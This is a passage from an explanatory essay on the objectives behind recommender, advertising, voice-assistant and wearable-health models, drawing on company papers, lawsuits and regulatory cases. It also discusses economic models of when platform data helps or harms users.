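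The labels record that a purchase followed an ad, whether or not the ad caused it. Someone who was going to buy the shoes anyway counts as a success, so the model can score well by finding people who are about to buy. In 2025 Meta began offering advertisers an option that aims for purchases that would not otherwise have happened. The need for such an option fits Kapczynski's view that the standard system predicts people's behaviour much better than it changes it.

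### Larger models trained on longer histories

Large recommendation models increasingly resemble language models, but they process people's actions instead of words. In 2024 Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that processes a person's history as a sequence and predicts what comes next. It improved metrics in live tests by 12.4%, and its quality rose predictably as the researchers added computing power. A company with such results can reasonably expect a return from spending more and keeping longer histories.

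Meta applied the same approach to advertising with GEM, its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, introduced in 2025. GEM learns from how people respond to ads and from what they do in the ordinary feed. Meta then uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that rank ads for live users. Meta reported that GEM raised ad conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. At the end of that year, it credited improvements to GEM and related systems with a 3.5% increase in ad clicks on Facebook.

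GEM is a clear example of what Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, since Meta uses records of people watching their friends' videos to help sell products such as shoes. The 5% rise in conversions is good for Meta and probably for its advertisers. People who saw the ads may have gained too, if they found products they wanted, but Meta didn't report how they felt about their purchases or whether they would have made them anyway.

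Better recommendations of non-advertising content also increase the space available for ads. Meta told investors that improvements to its recommendation systems raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in that same second quarter. By early 2026 Zuckerberg was describing plans to merge large language models with the feed and the advertising systems, in remarks that Bekavac and Mayer quote.

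These newer designs also make a company's preferences less separate from the model's predictions. In 2025 engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, described OneRec, a model that generates a list of videos directly, without separate retrieval and ranking stages. They train it partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and the reward combines predictions of several kinds of engagement. OneRec therefore learns the company's preferences during training, whereas a manager at X or Facebook could change the weights without retraining the prediction model. The engineers reported that the system was handling about a quarter of requests and had raised time spent by 0.54% in Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% in a lighter version.

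### Targets for time spent

Lawsuits over the effects of social media on young people have revealed some of the targets behind these systems. In a December 2015 email, Zuckerberg listed among his goals a 12% increase in time spent over the following three years. A later Instagram document listed "milestones" in which the average user's time would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Testifying in Los Angeles in February 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had once given its teams goals for time spent but had moved away from them. He said managers used the milestones to check how the company was doing, and argued that people use a service more when they find it valuable.

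People often spend more time on a service because they value it, but they also do so when they find it hard to put down, so time spent is not a reliable measure of value. Nor does a target for time spent prove that anyone was worse off. In a document that state attorneys general quoted in a 2023 complaint, a Meta employee put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270. Meta replied that the states had relied on selective quotations and cherry-picked documents. The figure does show that someone at the company had worked out what a teenager's continued use was worth.

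In 2021 The New York Times obtained an internal TikTok document explaining the app's recommendations, which TikTok confirmed was authentic. The document listed the company's aims as keeping users coming back and increasing the time they spent on the app. It also gave a simplified formula for scoring videos, which added up predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by a value.

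How a company handles a feature meant to reduce use is a more revealing test. According to a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general, TikTok tried a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour a day, and their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The attorney general alleges that TikTok released the tool without trying to make it more effective and measured its success partly by press coverage, and that a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context, and pointed to its safety features for teenagers.

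The commercial aim is usually harder to see in the prediction model than in any other step between a log entry and a revenue target. X's model and the one that estimates action rates in Meta's auction are both trained to forecast what people will do, and a charity could use the same forecasts. The companies' own interests are clearer in the extra reach X sold to subscribers, the launch rule that protected Facebook's points, and the bids in Meta's auction. YouTube's watch-time weighting is an older exception. If more companies adopt designs like OneRec, outsiders will have fewer separate weights to inspect.

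## Voice assistants and wearables: what measurement, filings and research papers show

A smart speaker records what people say in their kitchens, and a watch can record their pulse while they sleep, which makes this data more intimate than clicks. In companies' published research, engineers use it mostly to understand requests and detect illness, goals that users probably share. Evidence that such data also reaches advertising comes mainly from regulators and from outsiders who measured ad bids.

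### How a spoken request becomes training data

An Amazon Echo speaker waits for a "wake word", usually "Alexa", the name of Amazon's voice assistant. When it detects the word, it starts recording and sends the audio to Amazon's servers. One model turns the audio into text, and another identifies what the user wants, such as a song by a particular band.

To improve these models, Amazon needs examples of requests paired with the correct transcription and meaning. Traditionally, staff listen to a recording, type out what they hear and label what the person meant. According to *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy*, Amazon's page for British customers, the company trains its speech and language models on their requests, and people review a very small sample. Amazon's researchers also began to look for labels in what customers do after a request, as search engineers had done with clicks.

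*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a request for the band Imagine Dragons, which Alexa transcribes as "play maj and dragons". Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, but others repeat the request more clearly and get their music. The researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and grouped requests into sessions, with at most 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They counted a session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise.

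The system then works out whether a different wording would have done better. In a simple case with one alternative, it compares the original request's success rate with

P(customer goes on to try the new wording) × P(success with the new wording).

Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" from 100 customers. Ten are happy with the response, 40 give up, and 50 try again with "play imagine dragons", which works 90% of the time. The new wording scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, against 0.10 for the original, so Alexa will silently substitute the new wording the next time it hears the original. In live tests, this rewriting reduced failures by more than 30%. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a later version that worked in six languages and learned from new feedback every day.

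*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) used the same behaviour to retrain the model that interprets requests. If a customer's second attempt succeeds, the system uses the interpretation of that attempt as the correct label for the first. Signs of failure include cancelling, interrupting, and starting the next request with "no" or "I said". On a sample of 2,000 requests, the retrained model gave a better interpretation than the old one 367 times and a worse one 196 times, and nearly all the rest were ties. The net gain was 26 percentage points for knowledge questions but only 1 point for shopping, which could be due to chance. These results give no sign that Amazon was using the method to sell more goods, although the method can only correct misunderstandings, and Alexa may already have understood most shopping requests.

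An objective like this serves customers fairly well. Its main flaw is that it treats any interaction without a visible failure as a success. Someone who puts up with the wrong song, or doesn't realise that Alexa's answer was false, counts as satisfied.

### What happened when researchers talked to ten Echos

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) tested from outside the company whether Amazon uses Alexa requests for advertising as well as for speech recognition. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. Nine each simulated a person with a particular interest, such as fashion, pets or health. For each of the nine, software installed 50 popular "skills" (apps that other companies make for Alexa) in the relevant category and spoke to them in a synthetic voice.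 The tenth was a control with no skills.

The researchers then used browsers logged in to the ten Amazon accounts to visit 200 websites where ad bids are visible in the browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so higher bids for one profile suggest that advertisers have received information from its speaker.

Before the software spoke to any skills, bids for the nine profiles were about the same as for the control. Afterwards, they were significantly higher for six of the nine. The median bid for the pet owner was about 16 cents per thousand showings of an ad, compared with 3 cents for the control. Because the gap appeared only after the conversations, the control account is unlikely to have attracted low bids by chance.

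The paper's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times higher, is weaker evidence because it compares the highest bids for the health profile with the control's average. The health profile's bids as a whole were not significantly higher than the control's. Typical differences were also small in dollar terms. Even for the pet owner, the medians differed by only 13 cents per thousand ads. If each of the 46 million Echos then in the US had led to 1,000 such ads a month, advertisers would have offered about $6 million more a month, much of which would have gone to the websites showing the ads.

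The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. After the fashion profile used its skills, Amazon listed "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care" among that profile's advertising interests. This is evidence that Amazon was using Echo activity to profile people for ads, and it is more direct than the bids. The profiling was crude, though, as Amazon returned no interests for six of the nine profiles and later listed pet supplies for the one that had used only smart-home skills. Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed any of this, and the company amended its Alexa pages after the researchers released their findings.

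It is less clear whether Amazon passed data from the speakers to other advertisers. Forty-one companies matched their tracking identifiers with Amazon's, and they bid more on average than other advertisers for most of the profiles. But their average bid was also three times that of other advertisers for the control profile, which had never used a skill, so the difference could have another cause.

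The researchers could not follow the data once it was inside Amazon. They routed the speakers' traffic through a small computer that logged where it went, but encryption hid the contents. Every skill that loaded sent traffic to Amazon, and outside advertising and tracking services accounted for only 1.5% of all traffic. On the network, a request to a fashion skill looks the same whether Amazon uses it to improve speech recognition, to choose ads, or both. The ad profiles seem to have come from records of which skills each account used, since Amazon said it did not use the voice recordings themselves to target ads.

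### Children's recordings and accidental ones

Government investigators can demand internal records that researchers measuring network traffic don't see. In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over Alexa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default and used them to improve the assistant. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Until mid-2019, when parents deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued to use it. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to customers' recordings, and roughly half had no business need for it.

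Amazon said that it kept children's voice recordings to answer requests, to let parents review the recordings and to improve Alexa. The government replied that answering a request takes a few seconds, and that neither of the other purposes required Amazon to keep the recordings forever.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to settle. It said it had worked with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency behind the case, before launching its children's service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* sets out the terms. Besides paying the penalty, Amazon must delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them. The FTC explained that Amazon also can't use voice or location data to create or improve any product after a customer has asked for that data to be deleted. These terms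 limit the data Amazon can train on but don't change its training objective. They also didn't require Amazon to delete models it had already trained on the recordings, a remedy the FTC sought the same day from Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company.

The government's allegations were about product improvement, but a lawsuit by Google Assistant users was also about advertising. They alleged that the assistant sometimes mistook ordinary conversation for "Hey Google" and recorded it, and that these recordings led to targeted ads, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). They also alleged that Google used accidental recordings to improve speech recognition and sent some of them to outside contractors. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million, and a judge gave final approval on 13 October 2026. *Google's $68m Assistant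 privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. Apple had agreed to a similar $95 million settlement over its assistant, Siri, in December 2024, but said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles.

Neither settlement establishes whether recordings reached advertisers. Google settled before the trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. An ad for something you have just been talking about may appear because you also searched for it, or because you resemble other people who did. The size of the payment is weak evidence of what the recordings were worth, because a settlement also reflects the cost and risk of a trial.

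### What Amazon changed in 2025

Until March 2025, owners of some Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the setting kept audio at home by processing commands on the device. Amazon removed it on 28 March. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes the company's explanation to customers that its new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

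Amazon does not necessarily train on the recordings it receives. The company moved the affected customers to a setting under which it deletes each recording after processing the request. But people who don't let Amazon save their recordings lose Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025), which links the change to Amazon's efforts to make a profit from its speakers.

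Amazon was introducing Alexa+ at the time, a version of the assistant that can hold longer conversations and carry out tasks. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, the company keeps voice and text inputs, shopping history and information from linked accounts, such as email, to "provide, personalize, and improve our services". That wording is broad enough to cover shopping recommendations as well as better speech recognition. Customers can delete their recordings and transcripts, but Amazon may still keep other records of their interactions, such as attachments they shared, according to *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, its American privacy page. These documents set out what Amazon may do with the data, but not which records it uses to train Alexa+ or what it trains the models to do.

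### Training models on sensor data

Makers of watches and fitness bands have huge amounts of sensor data but few reliable labels, because most wearers never tell them about a diagnosis. Researchers therefore tend to train in two stages. They first train a large general-purpose model (a foundation model) on unlabelled data, with training targets derived from the data itself. They then use a much smaller set of survey answers and medical records to train simple models that detect particular conditions.

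*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Apple on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people who had agreed to take part in a study. The model uses 27 measures that Apple's devices calculate from raw sensor readings, such as steps, resting heart rate and walking speed. Each week of a person's data is arranged in a grid with 168 rows, one for each hour, and 54 columns, because each measure has a second column recording whether it is missing.

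During training, the model receives two weeks of data from the same person, with some of the data randomly removed, mixed in with weeks from other people, and has to identify which weeks belong together. The usual penalty is the same log loss as in click prediction, applied to the model's probability for the correct match. The model learns what is distinctive about a person's body and habits without needing any clicks. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct missing data, but it performed poorly.

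They then tested the model on 57 health-related tasks. Each score in the table is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen person or week with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pulse model is an earlier Apple model that uses the watch's optical sensor.

| | Weekly averages and basic personal details | Behavioural model | Pulse model | Both models |
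|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |

The behavioural model did especially well on sleep, partly because it has data for every hour of the night, while the pulse sensor takes only a few readings a day. Most people aren't pregnant in any given week, so even a model that scores 0.921 for pregnancy can produce many false alarms, and the score doesn't mean that 92% of the people it flags are pregnant. The participants were volunteers who owned Apple devices, and women and older people were underrepresented.

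Google's researchers had more success with reconstruction. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) describes a model trained on up to 40 million hours of heart rate, movement, skin temperature and other signals from more than 165,000 people. The model learns to fill in missing stretches of data. If the true heart rate is 72 and the model guesses 69, a typical penalty would be the squared error, 9. After this training, the model needs fewer labelled examples to recognise activities such as exercise. SensorLM, a later model, connects sensor readings with written language and used 60 million hours of data, according to *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* (2024).

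None of these objectives rewards a model for holding anyone's attention, but they do give companies a reason to collect more data. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that performance improved most when researchers increased model size and the amount of data together, and that the gains had not levelled off. The diminishing returns that Varian described may therefore be some way off for wearables. The papers are about training and don't cover the launch metrics that companies use for the finished apps.

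### Health apps that shared data with advertisers

A prediction that someone is pregnant could be useful both to her doctor and to a company that sells prams. The FTC has brought several cases over health data that reached advertising companies. These cases mostly involved information that people had entered into an app or website themselves, so they are not evidence about watch sensors.

Flo, a period-tracking app with more than 100 million users, had promised to keep their health data private. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the app had sent Facebook, Google and other companies records of users' activity, with labels showing, for example, that a user had entered a pregnancy. Flo settled without paying a fine and agreed to get users' consent before sharing their health data. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found Meta liable under California privacy law for collecting Flo users'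 data. Meta had denied collecting it improperly.

In February 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, agreed to pay $1.5 million over FTC allegations that it had made lists of customers who had bought particular medicines, including ones for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health-related ads. In May 2023 the company behind Premom, an ovulation tracker, agreed to pay $100,000 to the federal government and another $100,000 to two states and the District of Columbia, over claims that it had shared health data with Google and another company. Both companies also accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

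These apps shared data because it helped them measure their own advertising or find customers. Online shops send Meta their sales records for much the same reason. The apps did not depend mainly on selling ad space. Flo sells subscriptions, for example, and GoodRx earns fees when people use its discounts. Facebook's terms allowed it to use the data it received to improve its advertising systems, although the FTC's cases don't establish which models, if any, it trained on these apps' records.

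Similar data can therefore serve different objectives, depending largely on who is paying. Apple, whose researchers used pregnancy as a test case for a health model, makes most of its money from selling devices. Flo's pregnancy records went to companies that make most of their money from ads. The Echo falls in between, because customers pay for the speaker but Amazon also has a large advertising business. Buying a device gives people limited protection if its maker can earn more by using their data in another part of the company.

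### Keeping Fitbit data out of Google's ads

When Google wanted to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness bands and watches, the European Commission was concerned that Fitbit's database would give Google more data for personalised ads, as Silicon Republic reported. To win approval in December 2020, Google promised not to use health and wellness data from Fitbit users in the European Economic Area for its advertising. The promise covers GPS data and anything users enter by hand, and Google has to store all of it in a "data silo", separate from the data it uses for ads, according to the European Commission (2020).

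Google's advertising commitment lasts ten years, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more, according to Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*. Google must also let users decide whether its other services, such as Search and YouTube, can use some of their data. The advertising commitment doesn't prevent Google from collecting Fitbit data or training health models on it, and it doesn't cover people outside the European Economic Area.

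A traffic audit like the one Iqbal and colleagues carried out would be a poor way to check whether Google is keeping its promise, because a Fitbit can send the same readings to the same servers whether or not Google later copies them into an advertising system. The Commission's arrangement instead relies on an independent trustee with access to Google's records.

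## Economic models: when better data helps users and when it harms them

The European Commission kept Fitbit data out of Google's ads, but it isn't obvious that wearers would have lost anything if Google had used it. Economists have built models of when better data helps users and when it harms them.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) finds that a platform's data harms users under some conditions, as Zuboff fears, and helps them under others, as Varian expects.

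In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth, say, $1 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing, but the user can't tell them apart at first. Only bad products produce bad news, such as a fault or a hidden charge, and the user stops buying when it arrives. Bad news arrives at a rate γ, so if γ is 1 a month, a bad product takes a month on average to produce it.

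Some bad products are also "glossy", which means that something attractive about them hides the bad news for a while. The authors' examples include mobile games such as Candy Crush, which draw people in with sophisticated graphics and early success and then sell them extras. Gloss fades at a rate ρ, and bad news can arrive only once it has gone. On average, then, a user goes on buying a glossy product for

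1/ρ + 1/γ

If γ is 1 per month and ρ is 4 per month, the gloss lasts about a week and the user finds out after 1.25 months. If ρ is 0.1 per month and γ is unchanged, the gloss lasts 10 months and the user finds out after 11 months.

The user knows that some products are glossy, but not which ones. The platform knows which ones because it has watched similar customers, and the user doesn't realise that it knows. The platform charges whatever the user currently believes the product is worth. Users therefore always expect to break even, and they gain or lose only when their beliefs are wrong.

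Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones but none of the good ones are glossy. The user values any new product at 50 cents a month, which is right on average if the platform knows no more than the user. Now suppose the platform can recognise gloss. A product without it has a two-thirds chance of being good, so if the platform offers one, the user pays 50 cents for something worth about 67 cents on average, which is the helpfulness effect. The manipulation effect occurs if the platform offers a glossy product instead, and the user pays 50 cents for something worth nothing.

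The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. Users grow more confident with every month that passes without bad news, so the platform can keep raising the price until then. When the gloss wears off slowly (ρ = 0.1), a glossy product has an 82% chance of going three months without bad news, and by then the user will pay 70 cents. A product without gloss has only a 68% chance, because it might be an ordinary bad one. A platform that cares mostly about the next few months will therefore push the glossy product. When the gloss wears off quickly (ρ = 4), the glossy product's chance of going three months without bad news falls to 7%, and the platform does better by steering the user away from it. For any degree of patience, gloss that lasts long enough makes the user worse off and the platform better off than they would be without the data.

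A wider range of products makes this worse. In the example, a quarter of products are glossy, so a platform with two products has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy product, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. When ρ is small and users start with similar opinions of all the products, adding products therefore raises profits and lowers users' welfare. Users don't get the usual benefit of a wider range because the platform chooses which product to offer them.

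A real platform could favour glossy products unintentionally. If its engineers train a ranking model to predict purchases and ratings in the first month, but a product's problems take eleven months to appear, a glossy product will look like a good one in the training data. Using later returns or cancellations as labels would help, but the engineers would have to wait longer for them.

The result holds even if the platform recognises gloss imperfectly or can judge quality itself, but it depends on users never working out that the platform knows more than they do. Fully rational users could treat any unexpected recommendation as a warning, and the platform would then have no use for its knowledge of gloss. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) defend the assumption by arguing that most people don't understand what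 platforms can do with data. They leave open whether people would learn over time. Someone who has bought several disappointing products from the same app might well start to distrust its recommendations, even without finding out how it chose them.

### Sorting buyers into groups

Data can affect how much buyers pay even when they know exactly what a product is worth to them. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) considers a monopolist that can divide its customers into groups and charge each group a different price.

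Suppose that a product costs nothing to copy and has 18 potential buyers. Six value it at $1, six at $2 and six at $3. With a single price, the seller earns the most at $2, when 12 people buy and it takes $24. The six keenest buyers each gain $1, which comes to a third of a dollar per potential buyer. Now suppose that the seller receives data that sorts the buyers into three groups:

| | Value it at $1 | Value it at $2 | Value it at $3 | Most profitable prices |
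|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 2 | 4 | $1, $2 or $3 |
| Group B | 0 | 1 | 2 | $2 or $3 |
| Group C | 0 | 3 | 0 | $2 |

The seller earns $12 from group A whether it charges $1, $2 or $3, because a higher price loses just enough buyers to cancel out the gain. It earns $6 from group B at either price and $6 from group C, for a total of $24, the same as without the data.

If the seller charges the lowest of these prices, all 18 people buy, and their total surplus doubles from $6 to $12, or two-thirds of a dollar each. If it charges the highest, only nine people buy and nobody gains anything. The groups and the seller's revenue are the same in both cases.

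If the data instead reveals each person's exact value, the seller can charge everyone the most they would pay, earning $36 and again leaving buyers with nothing. Bergemann and his co-authors proved that sorting buyers can produce any division of value that meets three conditions: the seller earns at least as much as it would from a single price, buyers end up no worse off than if they had bought nothing, and the combined gains don't exceed what the product is worth to everyone. We can therefore tell very little about whether customers gain just from knowing that a company uses data to set prices.

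It's hard to see who would choose the groups that benefit buyers, since a seller that holds the data itself would rather know everyone's exact value. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in a working paper of the same title, imagine an internet company that gives sellers only the information that helps consumers, perhaps because of regulatory pressure or a longer-term business plan. Even then, the company would have to treat similar people differently. Of the six buyers in the example who value the product most, four are in group A and pay $1, while the other two pay $2. People who understood the system would have a reason to hide how much they wanted the product.

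Real data also limits how a company can group consumers, and the working paper shows that the range of outcomes can narrow when a seller knows only certain characteristics. *Screening and Segmenting*, a later extension by Heumann, Bergemann and Wang, lets the seller vary quality as well as price. The grouping that is best for consumers gives people who value the product equally the same quality at different prices. But *Screening and Segmenting* also identifies a condition under which any grouping harms consumers.

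### When the platform chooses what shoppers see

Many advertisers now give a platform a budget and a goal, and let its software choose who sees their ads. Bergemann and Bonatti (2024), in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, cite estimates that such campaigns make up more than 80% of digital advertising. Their model suggests that a platform can match people with products perfectly and still keep most of the benefit.

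Each seller in the model offers versions of its product that range from basic to premium. Some shoppers use the platform, and the rest go to the sellers' own websites or shops. The platform knows how much each of its shoppers would value every product. It shows each shopper one ad from the seller whose product they would value most, and the ad offers the version that creates the most value after production costs.

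Anyone who sees the seller's ad on the platform can buy from the seller's website instead, so the ad has to offer at least as good a deal. This limits what the seller can charge the platform's shoppers, but it also gives the seller a reason to make the deals on its website worse.

The first case has only one seller. Suppose half of its shoppers are keen and would pay $3 for each unit of quality, while the rest would pay $2. Making a version costs half the square of its quality, in dollars. The seller can't tell who is keen on its website, so it has to keep the premium version cheap enough that keen shoppers don't settle for the basic one. The table shows the seller's most profitable website offers as more shoppers move to the platform.

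| Share of shoppers on the platform | Basic version on the website | Premium version on the website | Keen shopper's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 1 for $2 | Quality 3 for $8 | $1 |
| One third | Quality 0.5 for $1 | Quality 3 for $8.50 | $0.50 |
| Half | Not sold | Quality 3 for $9 | $0 |

Keen shoppers get the same surplus on the platform as on the website, so they all lose as the platform grows. The other shoppers get a better product on the platform, of quality 2, but they pay $4 for it, which is exactly what it is worth to them. The data improves the match but leaves neither kind of shopper better off.

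The sellers don't keep most of the gain either. When there are several sellers, shoppers trust the ad to show their best match and look no further, so a seller that won't pay for ads loses every shopper on the platform. The platform can therefore demand nearly all of the sellers' profits from those shoppers. It only has to compensate sellers for the sales they give up by making their own websites worse. As the platform's share of shoppers approaches 100%, consumer surplus falls towards zero.

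Bergemann and Bonatti also consider advertising to cohorts, groups of people who rank the sellers in the same order. The platform still shows people an ad from their favourite seller, but the seller no longer learns how much each person would pay. The seller has to offer everyone in the cohort the same choice of versions and prices, so it can't earn more from keen shoppers by lowering the quality of the basic version on its website. In the example, the seller would go back to selling the basic version at quality 1, and keen shoppers would get their $1 back, however large the platform was. With several sellers, consumers' surplus also rises under a technical condition on what the platform's data reveal. Some people on the platform get a product that suits them less well, and the platform earns less from ads. A privacy rule can therefore help consumers by changing what sellers can charge, even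 if nobody minds being tracked.

The basic model's weakest assumption is that shoppers consider only one seller. In an extended version, the platform also shows ordinary links to all the sellers' offers alongside the ad. Sellers then compete for the same shoppers, prices fall, and the platform can't charge as much for ads. Most real shopping sites and search engines show some unpaid results, so the basic model probably overstates how much value platforms take. The lower ad prices also give a reason why a platform might let ads push unpaid results further down the page.

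Perfect matching may not be the best policy even for a platform that wants to help consumers. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (Li, 2026) starts with a single seller whose customers value its product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. The seller charges $50. If the platform hides the product from people who value it at between $65 and $75, the seller cuts its price to $45, because fewer of its remaining customers would have paid $50 anyway. The people who can't see the product lose, but the others gain slightly more in total.

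With two competing sellers, the platform can hide some consumers' preferred product from them instead of excluding them altogether. Each seller then loses some customers who strongly prefer its product and would pay more for it, and gains some who like it less and would leave if the price rose, so raising prices becomes less profitable for both. In Li's main example, the best policy combines this with some exclusion and raises consumers' total surplus by about 41%. The policy works only if sellers can't set personalised prices and consumers can't find the hidden product elsewhere. A platform that earns commission may have little reason to try it.

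AI shopping assistants can also lead people to worse choices, even when the assistants judge products correctly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models people who give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. Suppose someone would buy an excellent vacuum cleaner if the only alternative were a poor one. If an assistant correctly recommends the excellent cleaner along with a mid-range one, the excellent cleaner's higher price stands out, and the person may switch to the mid-range one even though the saving doesn't make up for the worse quality. This can happen even if the excellent cleaner has become cheaper. Consumers as a whole may still gain, and an AI agent that chose the product itself would avoid the faulty comparison. However, the model assumes that the AI already knows what each person wants, which is hard to learn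 from clicks.

### When people do what they would rather not

In the models so far, users lose because a seller or platform seeks more profit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a platform that can harm its users even though its only aim is to make them happy. It can't observe how happy they are, so it relies on how long they stay.

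The paper compares such a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it. The guests may love crisps, or they may wish somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the authors treat the considered self's wishes as what the person really wants. While the considered self is interested, each post is worth v on average. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W. After each post, there is a chance q that the considered self still wants to continue. There is also a chance p that the post appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person carries on regardless. The authors call this quality "moreishness". The average number of posts someone sees in a visit is

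1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and their net benefit, compared with spending the time elsewhere, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time until the considered self has had enough. The second covers the posts the person sees afterwards, which bring no benefit and use up time. Moreishness raises the number of posts the person sees but lowers the benefit. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

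| Feed | q | p | Posts seen per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Most moreish that people will accept | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

If the platform tests the second and third feeds against the original, both raise the average visit from four posts to five. One makes users better off and the other makes them worse off, but the platform can't tell which is which from the length of visits. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until they reach eight posts, at which point people get no net benefit from them. Beyond that point, users suddenly stop visiting altogether, even though the platform's launch metric had improved with every earlier change.

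Moreishness can be good for people, because they may also enjoy moreish posts more. If v rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 rise in p, the net benefit increases from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. The platform, still trying to lengthen visits, raises p to about 0.88, where people see between 11 and 12 posts and again get no net benefit.

An honest competitor would help users somewhat in this model. If a better app raised the value of spending time elsewhere from 1 to 1.5, the longest visit the platform could get in the original example would fall from eight posts to about five. But the platform would still choose the feed that left people no better off than if they had gone elsewhere.

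The model assumes that people correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit. They lose control once the app is open, but they decide sensibly whether to open it, so their net benefit never falls below zero. People who are too optimistic would keep coming back to a feed that made them worse off, and the platform would not see a sudden loss of users that might reveal the problem. The model also leaves out habits that grow stronger with use. However, real platforms know more than how long people stay. They can run surveys and see who comes back the next day, and the paper suggests using this kind of information to distinguish impulsive use from use that people value on reflection. Experiments on real feeds can test whether people's impulses and considered wishes differ enough to matter.

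Users might also try to train the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to people who skip tempting content so that the platform will show them something better. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes on average, and a useful one for four. If they always watch the useful ones, they have to skip more than 60% of the tempting ones before the useful ones bring the platform more viewing time. Each skip means missing something they would have enjoyed a little, so only people who plan far enough ahead will do it, and the others end up with the feed that suits the platform.

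A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click, can make this much easier because people can show what they want without giving up so many videos. X's "Not interested" option is somewhat similar, although the company decides how much weight it carries. Shirali assumes that the algorithm correctly infers what users are doing, but a real one may treat a skipped video as a sign of boredom with the whole app.

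### Advertising, subscriptions and persuasion

How a platform makes money affects which of these feeds it would choose. In the example with v = 2, a platform paid for each post that people see would choose the most moreish feed, with eight posts per visit. One that charges users for each visit can charge no more than the visit is worth to them, so it would choose the original feed over the moreish ones. Charging users directly therefore removes the reason to waste their time, but the platform could charge up to 4 per visit and keep the whole benefit for itself.

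Acemoglu, Daniel Huttenlocher, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius compared advertising with subscriptions in a 2024 model in which some people misunderstand what ads tell them. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) point out that even informative ads can persuade people to pay too much when such misunderstandings occur. They also note that Acemoglu and his co-authors have proposed a tax on advertising as one remedy. A subscription wouldn't protect people from every such mistake, since a subscription can also look better than it is.

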